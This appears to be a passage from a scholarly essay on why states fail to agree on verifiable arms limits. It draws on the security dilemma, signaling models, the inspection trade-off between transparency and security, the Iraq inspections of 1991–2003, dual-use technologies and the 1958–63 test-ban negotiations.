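Fearon also argues that the record of negotiations can understate the fear of cheating. Governments that expect any possible limit to fail through cheating have no reason to bargain over its terms. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign a vague agreement for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. Serious talks take place mainly where both sides think they can solve the enforcement problem, so they argue about who concedes what. Case studies of trade rounds and arms talks do find more haggling over terms than worry about cheating, but a historian who studies only negotiations will miss the limits that governments never negotiated because they feared cheating.

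### Arming out of fear

The cases so far involve a state that wants to cheat, but distrust can also destroy a limit that both states would rather keep.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes a dilemma in which many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe. A person can bar the windows of a house without alarming the neighbours, but states have fewer harmless precautions. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas a superior British fleet could never bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was partly right, but the British often forgot that their navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. The fleet Britain needed for its own defence therefore also threatened any other country with a coast.

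A government that is sure of its own good intentions, and assumes that others can see them, tends to take its rival's alarm as proof of hostility. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggression, and hinted that any country that objected to it must have a guilty conscience.

Fear can also keep a government from considering mutual restraint at all. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money for no advantage, but Britain would be much worse off if Russia built alone. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

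But a government that understands the security dilemma can make the opposite mistake and try to reassure an aggressor. Jervis thinks that British leaders, partly because of their views on how the First World War began, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances who needed reassurance. That policy would have suited an insecure Germany but was disastrous with Hitler's.

### How much trust is enough?

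The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this problem, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested his model in a laboratory. In the model, a state is either benign or hostile. A benign state ranks the outcomes as in the stag hunt, and a hostile one ranks them as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival being benign.

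A benign state gets 2 if both states hold back, 1 if it builds alone, 0 if both build and −1 if it alone holds back. Let t be its trust in its rival, measured as the probability that the rival is benign, and suppose that a benign rival will hold back while a hostile one will build. The state's expected payoff is 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, if it holds back and t if it builds. Holding back is at least as good as building only if t is 0.5 or more, the same threshold as in the earlier stag hunt.

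Both sides have to pass this test. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival is benign may still build, because it thinks the rival is only 40 percent sure that the government is benign and will therefore build too.

The threshold also depends on vulnerability. If a state that holds back alone loses 9 instead of 1, a benign state needs to be 90 percent sure before it holds back. Jervis considers this fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and points to the American debate over whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, so it could wait. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. People who agreed about Soviet intentions could still have disagreed about the programme.

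This does not mean that most arms races are misunderstandings. Suppose that each state is benign with probability one third, independently of the others, and that every state knows these odds. One third is below the threshold, so a benign state that must choose just once will build, as will a hostile one. But both states are benign in only one pair in nine. Distrust would be a tragic mistake for that pair and justified in the other eight.

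### Can a state prove its good faith?

Promises do little to reassure a rival, because a hostile state can make them as easily as a benign one. A costly signal is an action that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that such signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

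Offensive realists, who think that anarchy pushes states to assume the worst of each other, doubt that states can usefully signal peaceful intentions. They argue that a benign state will be too frightened to make a concession that leaves it exposed. If the concession is safe, a hostile state will make it too and wait for a better chance to attack.

Kydd answers this by dividing the problem into two rounds. The stakes in the first may be smaller or larger than in the second, which matters most. A hostile state can exploit its rival now, or hold back to win its trust and exploit it later. A benign state has to risk exploitation now to get mutual restraint later.

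With the payoffs above and trust at one third, a hostile state would rather exploit its rival immediately if the first-round stakes are at least two thirds as large as those in the second. A benign state will hold back as long as they are no more than twice as large. Between those bounds, only benign states hold back in the first round, so a rival can tell which type it faces. For any t below 0.5, this requires first-round stakes between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t) times those of the second.

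That range never disappears, so Kydd concluded that benign states can always reassure each other, however distrustful they are at first. But the range becomes very narrow. With trust at 0.1, the first-round stakes must be between 20 and 25 percent of those in the second. Governments cannot measure the importance of a concession that precisely.

The result also depends on how much a hostile state values victory. With these payoffs, its best result is worth 2, the same as a benign state's. If exploiting a rival were worth 3 to a hostile state, no first-round stakes would separate the two types once trust fell below one in eight. The condition in Kydd's earlier article applies here, because an untrustworthy state with more to win will also take more risks.

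Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The computer paired them at random, told each player their own type and the odds that their partner was benign, and varied the first-round stakes. Players who held back when the stakes were high were more likely to be benign than those who held back when the stakes were low, and their partners trusted them more. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to reach mutual restraint when first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts.

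But they overcame initial distrust far less often than Kydd's model predicts. When initial trust was one third, even pairs of benign players ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, which have more time, more advice and far more to lose. However, the students knew the exact payoffs and the true odds, which no government does.

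Jervis recommended replacing one large exchange with a series of small ones, similar to Kydd's first round. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before it risks more, and a single betrayal does little damage. Small steps also reduce the temptation to cheat, so they help with hostile rivals as well as frightened ones. But a hostile state may behave well in the small steps to prepare for a large betrayal, which is the problem Kydd models.

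Some signals expose the sender to much less danger. Between 1985 and 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile, eased emigration for persecuted Soviet Jews and opened up public debate. Western governments came to trust Soviet intentions more, although none of these reforms required the Soviet Union to give up any weapons.

### Do rivals need trust at all?

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that the real obstacle is the rivals' conflicting aims. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it and are building weapons for that purpose, so better communication would only make the conflict clearer. He accepts talks and military contacts but warns against turning them into negotiations, and quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that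 arms control works best when needed least. As evidence, he cites the Soviet missile build-up after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and a long record of Soviet and Russian violations, including those that preceded the American withdrawals from the INF and Open Skies treaties.

Oye uses the name Deadlock for the situation Trachtenberg describes, in which at least one side prefers mutual building to mutual restraint. For that side, P is higher than R, so a return to building is no punishment, and no amount of inspection will deter it from breaking the limit. Oye advises scholars to consider this possibility before asking why rivals missed a deal that would have helped them both.

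But the violations are weak evidence of Deadlock. A state that cheats in secret wants its rival to go on holding back, which is the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma. A state that preferred an open arms race could stay out of the treaty or withdraw from it. Even a government that wants to change the international order may still prefer to save money if its rival does the same. Trachtenberg's evidence is stronger as a warning about enforcement. He complains that Washington was slow to call out Russian violations, and a slow response has the same effect as poor detection.

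The opposite view is that good monitoring can make trust unnecessary. The detection condition has no term for trust. If the chance of detection, q, is high enough, even a state that wants to cheat will hold back because it expects to lose by cheating. Trust then matters only when monitoring falls short. With T at 13 and q at 0.4, a hostile state will cheat and a benign one will not, so whether it is wise to sign depends on which type the rival is likely to be.

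This view is more hopeful, but it assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual building, that each believes the other will act on what it finds, and that cheating would not bring an advantage so large or sudden that no response could undo it. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what a rival will want later. Inspection can still give warning, though, which reduces the fear.

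Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the present obstacle arises before trust or monitoring becomes an issue. Leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing do not think the lack of an agreement is harmful enough to worry about, and each has reason to fear that seeming eager to negotiate will invite demands for concessions elsewhere, such as in Ukraine. In the detection condition, this means R is only slightly above P. The situation is less final than Deadlock, because a frightening crisis could widen the gap, but a narrow gap also makes cheating harder to deter. If P, the value of mutual building, is 2 instead of 1, a cheater who is discovered loses only 9, and with T at 5 the necessary chance of detection doubles from 0.11 to 0.22. Rivals who are less afraid of an arms race therefore need closer inspections to maintain a limit, but a state will let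 its rival inspect only so much.

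## Why is it costly to check that a limit is being kept?

The main drawback of an inspection is the information it reveals. An inspector who enters a factory to look for banned missiles also sees the permitted ones, the machine tools and the layout of the site. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off, because the openness that proves compliance may also help a rival to attack or outbuild the inspected country. They leave inspectors' pay and travel out of the calculation, since inspectors cost very little compared with missiles.

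In 1951, as Coe and Vaynman document, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that more thorough mutual inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. It expected the Soviet Union, which then had little intelligence on American atomic research, to gain heavily from inspecting it. It expected the United States to gain more from general impressions of the other country, because Soviet society was so closed. The Soviet government also raised the problem of inspections exposing secrets at the United Nations in 1959, when it proposed inspections that would become more intrusive as disarmament advanced.

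### What an agreement without inspections needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state, the builder, may arm itself, and another, the watcher, tries to find out whether it does. The two are also bargaining over something both want, such as territory. The model runs through many short periods, each with the same steps:

1. The watcher offers the builder a share of what they are disputing, or gives up on bargaining and starts a war or an arms race.
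2. The builder decides whether to let inspectors in, and accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, the builder may secretly invest in a new weapon. The attempt costs C and succeeds with probability λ.
4. The watcher notices a failed attempt with probability q, which is higher if the builder has let inspectors in. It always learns of a successful one, because the builder wants to use its new strength in bargaining.

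Without an agreement, the builder invests in arms and keeps inspectors out because they might learn something useful in a war, and the watcher would then offer it less. The builder is not trying to hide its arming, which the watcher already expects. The watcher may accept the situation, or it may attack or build its own weapons before the balance shifts.

Under an agreement, the builder promises not to arm, and the watcher gives it a larger share in return. If the watcher catches the builder cheating, the larger share ends. The simplest agreement has no inspections, so the watcher depends on unilateral monitoring, which means satellites, spies, intercepted messages and anything else that needs no help from the other side. Coe and Vaynman prove that such an agreement is possible exactly when

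d[λ + q(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − C

As in the detection condition, d is the weight a state gives to the next period. S is what the two states save by avoiding the arming or conflict that would otherwise follow, and it is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the builder would be with the weapon than if the watcher caught and punished it.

The right side is the builder's expected gain from cheating for one period. It equals the chance of getting the weapon times the weapon's value, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the builder's expected loss. The builder stops receiving its reward if the weapon succeeds, because success is visible, or if the attempt fails and the watcher notices.

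Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 0.9, S is 10, G is 50 and C is 0.5. With these values, the watcher needs much better detection as the builder gets faster at making the weapon.

| Chance of getting the weapon in one period (λ) | Expected gain from cheating | Most the builder can expect to lose | Chance of detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 9 | 0.93 |
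| 0.25 | 10.75 | 9 | No chance is enough |

A more valuable weapon has a similar effect. If G rises from 50 to 60 while λ stays at 0.1, the necessary chance of detection rises from 0.38 to 0.49. Civilian uses make cheating harder to detect, because the watcher may mistake the work for something harmless. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships, which are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships, to be easier to limit without inspections than equally powerful cyber weapons.

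### When inspectors see too much

If satellites and spies are not good enough, the builder can raise q by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman first imagine inspectors who could learn only whether the builder was arming. With such inspectors, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, and would never need perfect detection.

Both sides prefer an agreement to limit a weapon that the builder can make quickly and the watcher can answer only slowly, if inspectors would notice any work on it at once. Signing does not weaken the watcher, because it could respond to a violation as quickly as it could have responded to the same work without an agreement. If the builder complies, both sides save the cost of arming.

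This result depends on the inspectors reporting in time. Coe and Vaynman's proof assumes periods so short that the builder has almost no chance of finishing the weapon within one. That assumption fails in the bottom row of the table, where the builder cheats even if the watcher is certain to notice at the end of the period. Under the detection condition, yearly inspections fail for the same reason when T is above 21. If a state could finish a weapon between two visits, the inspectors would have to stay permanently. The result also assumes that the watcher can reward the builder with a larger share of something divisible, and rivals may have nothing suitable to divide.

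Real inspectors learn more than whether the builder is complying, which tempts the watcher to sign the agreement, find out where the builder is weak, and then attack or build the weapons that best exploit the weakness. The watcher cannot credibly promise not to do this, so the builder restricts what inspectors may see. The watcher can then no longer be sure that the builder is complying.

If an agreement requires too little openness, the builder would cheat because the watcher would probably miss it, but if it requires too much, the watcher would rather exploit what its inspectors have learned than keep the agreement. When preventing cheating takes more openness than the watcher can be trusted not to exploit, the two states cannot agree on a limit that would benefit them both.

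Suppose a government can safely open up only enough to give its rival a 0.4 chance of detecting cheating each year. The rivals in the earlier example could then agree on the limit that needs a chance of 0.11, but not on the one with T at 13, which needs 0.56. They could still agree on the second limit if they made it shallower, since 0.4 is enough once T falls to 10.2. They could also invent a kind of inspection that reveals less, which would raise the 0.4 maximum.

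Coe and Vaynman also model the case where both states can arm. The limit then has to fit under both states' ceilings, so a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent it.

How hard a limit is to check depends partly on what it covers. To check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, inspectors would have to visit reactors and processing plants, which are large, few and slow to produce it. A ban on turning that material into bombs would be much harder to check, because a state could do the work quickly at any of its military bases and pass it off as tests of ordinary explosives.

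How much inspection a government will accept depends on what else the inspectors would see. Outsiders already know much of what an inspector might notice in a country with a free press and privately owned plants, but where the army runs the plants and also protects the government from its own people, an inspector might discover corruption, weak units or dissent. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect open countries to agree on limits more easily with each other than with closed ones.

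The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that easy access to the bases would also have given the United States targets for a future attack, so Iran might have refused any deal that included it.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to check. Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections failed because of the trade-off.

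Iraq was strongly tempted to cheat. It had already possessed chemical and biological weapons, had come very close to a nuclear one, and still had the experts to start again. American intelligence could not be relied on to catch it. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards it hid most of its biological programme, which outsiders discovered only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, but this was mostly presumption. They knew Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

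Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To prove the suspension, it would have had to let inspectors into places Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them, and an inspector could have learned how his guards worked and how to get past them. The Special Security Office was in charge of both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so questioning its officers about weapons meant questioning his bodyguards.

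Saddam had good reason to be afraid. The United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Those teams worked for UNSCOM, which was supposed to be neutral, so appointing a neutral inspector to report only whether a state is complying may not remove the trade-off.

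Coe and Vaynman take much of their evidence from a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every time Iraq obstructed a visit, the site was a palace or belonged to the security services. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be protecting himself.

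After the United States invaded in 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country thoroughly enough to establish that the weapons did not exist, at modest cost and despite an insurgency. Coe and Vaynman take this as proof that adequate inspections were always physically possible. They conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted such inspections and there would have been no war.

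That conclusion depends on their view that Washington wanted to overthrow Saddam largely because of the weapons. If it also had other reasons, even complete proof of disarmament might not have saved him. And because Iraq planned to start again, a single clean inspection would have been worth little, and the inspectors would have had to stay permanently. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that Iraq turned inspectors away to protect its ruler rather than its weapons. Koblentz also found no evidence for the popular theory that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, and a good deal against it.

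### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

The trouble over the palaces came from the nature of Saddam's regime, but some technologies make inspections risky for any government. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace the difficulty to two properties of technologies with both civilian and military uses.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four features:

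- what the technology looks like;
- whether the military and civilian versions need different equipment and methods;
- whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way;
- how fast a state could convert the civilian version.

Inspectors have to look more closely when a military technology is harder to distinguish from a civilian one. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries. But the nerve agent sarin and the industrial chemical ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids, so an inspector has to take samples to tell them apart.

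Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated, which makes them risky to inspect because an inspector who looks at one use may learn about others. If a treaty limited armed drones, inspectors would have to visit factories that make civilian ones. There they might discover weaknesses in military drones that the treaty did not cover, learn which factories to bomb in a war, and pick up trade secrets useful to their own country's companies. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, poor distinguishability between military and civilian uses raises the amount of transparency needed to verify a treaty, and high integration lowers the amount a state can safely allow.

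To test this, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution, from torpedoes, airships and machine guns to lasers and cyber weapons. They compared existing lists of technologies with the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure nothing was missing. They left out components and supporting technologies such as semiconductors because states have had little interest in limiting these, so counting them would have made the theory look more successful than it is.

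Five of the 24 technologies changed enough over time to count twice, which gives 29 episodes in four groups.

| Military use is | Armed forces and industry use it | Expected problem | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | For a few purposes | Little difficulty with inspections | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish | For a few purposes | Inspections must be intrusive, but states can tolerate them | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
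| Easy to distinguish | For many purposes | Inspections reveal too much, but states can restrict them or do without | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to distinguish | For many purposes | Inspections must be intrusive and reveal too much | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone", and they expect artificial intelligence to fall into it. States made almost no agreements on weapons in this group. They made many on ships, aircraft and other easily recognised weapons, usually relying on their own intelligence to check compliance or limiting where inspectors could go. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

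### Anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved from the easiest group to the hardest within about fifteen years. The first satellites were simple, and each did one job. According to Vaynman and Volpe, an American intelligence analyst found in 1969 that anyone who knew what to look for could usually work out a Soviet satellite's purpose from public information about its orbit and radio signals. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for inspections. American officials thought they could detect a violation on their own. They also saw little reason for anyone to cheat, because ballistic missiles were a cheaper and more effective way to deliver a warhead.

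In the 1970s spacecraft became much better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began to use them for shipping and surveying. Inspectors would therefore have had to look more closely to find a weapon, and would have learned more about everything else they inspected.

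The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators often asked for the ban to include the Space Shuttle, an American spacecraft that had not yet flown. The Americans refused because they did not intend to use it as a weapon, but they struggled to prove this. The Americans also suspected that the Soviet Union would hide weapons on its satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, because spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections could reveal information whose disclosure would "create an unacceptable risk".

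The first round of talks on anti-satellite weapons stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the same two governments signed SALT II, the second treaty on long-range missiles. The collapse of détente, which some scholars blame, therefore does not easily explain the failure to limit anti-satellite weapons. In the late 1980s the two governments agreed to intrusive inspections of missiles and still could not agree on anti-satellite weapons. Because the rivals were the same in both sets of talks, the comparison suggests that the technology was the obstacle, and it is the best evidence Vaynman and Volpe offer. But Washington may simply have wanted the weapon, which it successfully tested in 1985, and a government that wants to keep a weapon has reason to stress that nobody could verify a ban on it.

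### Nuclear inspections and an unverified ban

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and a country can do most of the work towards a bomb as part of an openly civilian programme. In 1955 an American official expected that checking such programmes would require complete access to the plants. Yet under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, most states have accepted intrusive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear plants are not supplying weapons programmes.

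Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors learn little beyond the nuclear programme, because nuclear plants stand apart from other industries and from most military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no danger to their country's other defences. They also thought inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give the Soviets less reason to attack. President Lyndon Johnson tried to calm the fear of industrial spying by offering to put America's civilian nuclear plants under inspection.

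These inspections are weaker evidence about limits between equals. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own nuclear weapons and pressed weaker states to give up the option of building them, so power may explain why those states signed. The isolation of nuclear technology helps explain why they could accept the inspectors.

Isolation also did not help in Iraq, which belonged to the treaty when it hid its nuclear programme before the Gulf War. Because of that discovery, the IAEA sought wider powers, which it obtained through an additional agreement in 1997. Nuclear technology had the same few uses in West Germany and Iraq, but Saddam had put his own security service in charge of his weapons programmes. The risk of an inspection therefore depends on how a government organises a technology as well as on the technology itself.

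The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the one exception in the dead zone. Biotechnology after 1953 belongs there because medicine and industry use it widely, and much of the research that leads to a vaccine could also lead to a weapon. The convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides for no inspections, which the Soviet Union would have considered too intrusive. The United States accepted this because it saw little military value in the weapons and had already decided to end its own programme. It assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat, but the Soviet government secretly built up a large biological weapons programme.

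The convention is an exception to the rule about technology, but it fits Coe and Vaynman's condition, because a watcher that thinks G is small will accept a low chance of detection. American officials badly underestimated G, and the agreement did not restrain the Soviet Union. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that having no treaty might have been better than having one the Soviet Union could break so easily.

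Later attempts to add inspections failed. Even after the Soviet programme came to light, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman take this from Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the Soviet programme.

### Judgement calls and rival explanations

Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology as high or low on both properties by weighing several features, without a formula. Their treatment of chemical and biological technology shows how much these judgments matter. Both technologies have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they place chemical technology in the group where states can tolerate inspections, and modern biotechnology in the dead zone.

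Their reason is that chemical companies eventually accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, while biotechnology companies strongly opposed them. The classification is therefore based partly on the outcome it was supposed to predict. The difference has some independent support, since the chemical industry was older and already heavily regulated, and had fewer secrets to lose. But someone who did not know how the talks had ended might well have put both technologies in the same group.

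Twenty-nine episodes are also few once they are divided into four groups, with only two in the easiest group and five in the hardest. Vaynman and Volpe count at least five of the 29 as neither supporting nor contradicting their theory, including cases in which victors imposed the limits on a defeated country. Of the six technologies that were hard to distinguish but had few uses, three led to agreements and three did not. This fits their prediction of "modest" prospects, but almost any mixture of success and failure would fit it too.

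Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Because the settings differ in period, weapons and type of government, the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to one rivalry. But there are only three, and they do not establish how often the trade-off prevents limits between smaller rivals.

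The theories can also explain the same agreement differently. Coe and Vaynman think better satellites made the first SALT agreement possible in 1972, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it more to the growing difference between military missiles and civilian space rockets. Both changes happened in the same few years, so this case alone cannot show which mattered more.

Governments may also use the fear of spying as an excuse to refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman's best reply to this suspicion is that the Soviet Union accepted inspections where it had nothing to hide. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed inspections that threatened no Soviet base or factory. But the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe on its own territory, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and hoped to gain the moral high ground.

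Other scholars see domestic politics as the most serious obstacle to arms control, and Coe and Vaynman count Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) among these works. On this view, worries about espionage sometimes get in the way, but agreements mostly fail because factions within a country cannot agree on how much verification is enough. Hawks demand more than the rival state will accept and reject the lower level that doves would settle for.

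Coe and Vaynman reply that this quarrel would be easy to settle if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, because the two sides could then adopt whatever level of monitoring satisfied the most suspicious faction in either country. But that level, they argue, exposes too many secrets. A 1984 American dispute over this trade-off between monitoring and secrecy supports their argument. During talks on banning chemical weapons, Pentagon officials proposed unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that Soviet inspectors could then enter sensitive sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

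The reply works for hawks who want to be sure that the rival is complying, but not for those who oppose any limit and demand impossible inspections to prevent one. Domestic politics also affects how severe the trade-off seems. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled them.

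## Why did the Cuban missile crisis produce a hotline and only a partial test ban?

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By August 1963 they had agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow and on a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They also tried to ban underground tests but failed. The same leaders negotiated all three measures in the same months, so distrust alone cannot explain why the underground ban failed.

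The ideas of a hotline and a test ban both predated the crisis. American and Soviet draft disarmament treaties of early 1962 included a fast link between the two leaders, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*. The two governments had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958.

### Twenty inspections or three

The test-ban talks grew out of fear of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris, which contributed to the death of a crew member. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) follows the talks through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more, about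 a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while their diplomats worked on these questions.

Soviet negotiators first wanted a veto over inspections. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested fixing a yearly number of inspections instead, so that nobody would have to vote on each one. He thought a small number would do, because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect" on both sides. The two sides argued about the number for the next four years.

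| Date | Yearly inspections the United States and Britain wanted in the Soviet Union | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The gap was even smaller in private. President Kennedy had authorised his chief arms control official, William Foster, to settle at five, but the Soviet side would not go above three.

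Khrushchev also thought the Americans had gone back on their word, because he believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy (1963) replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

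The two sides disagreed about what to discuss first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections and leave the details for later, while Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted to know how inspections would work before they agreed on a number. In their joint letter of April 1963, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan admitted that this had led to an impasse. Each side feared that if it gave way on the number, it would give something up and still not get a treaty. This is the hard bargaining that Fearon describes, but because the two sides were bargaining over verification itself, haggling over terms is harder to separate from fear of cheating here than in his model.

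### What a seismometer could tell

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the Earth. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. Background noise can hide that first movement in a weak tremor, so it was much easier to detect a small underground explosion than to prove that it was not an earthquake.

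According to an American assessment from the late 1950s in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the United States could use instruments placed around the Soviet Union to detect and identify 90 to 100 percent of explosions of ten kilotons or more in the air or near the ground. It could detect underground explosions of that size just as reliably but could not identify them.

Data from American underground tests in Nevada in 1958 then made the problem look worse. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. The true figure was about zero, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Romney had overestimated both the number of earthquakes and the size of explosion needed to produce a given signal. Soviet scientists rightly challenged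 the American figures, but the error took years to come to light because the Air Force kept its work secret.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, gave another reason to worry about hidden tests. He calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity might make its signal as much as 300 times weaker. Hiding ten kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. By 1965 an American project to fire just a tenth of a kiloton in a cavity had cost more than $3.2 million, and digging had not begun. The theory outraged Soviet delegates because it implied that the Americans expected them to cheat on a massive scale.

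By March 1963 the Americans had better instruments and earthquake records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) summarises testimony to Congress that month that about 170 shallow earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union were strong enough to be mistaken for an explosion of two or three kilotons. American instruments could positively identify 20 of them as earthquakes and gave some evidence that another 75 were. Nobody could explain the remaining 75 from seismic data alone.

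Suppose that secret tests were hidden among 75 unexplained tremors, and that inspectors chose which ones to visit at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there were five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 | 7% | 30% |
| 7 | 9% | 40% |
| 10 | 13% | 52% |

None of the inspection quotas proposed in 1963 gave inspectors much chance of finding a single test. Inspectors could have improved their odds by using intelligence reports to choose where to go, but they could also have visited the right place and found nothing. In 1959 Harold Brown, the scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought that inspections had a "very small" chance of success. Seven inspections would have been more useful than three against a series of tests, which a state usually needs to develop a weapon. But the difference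 between five and three is modest, and it is hard to believe that it alone kept two governments from a treaty both said they wanted.

### What each side feared

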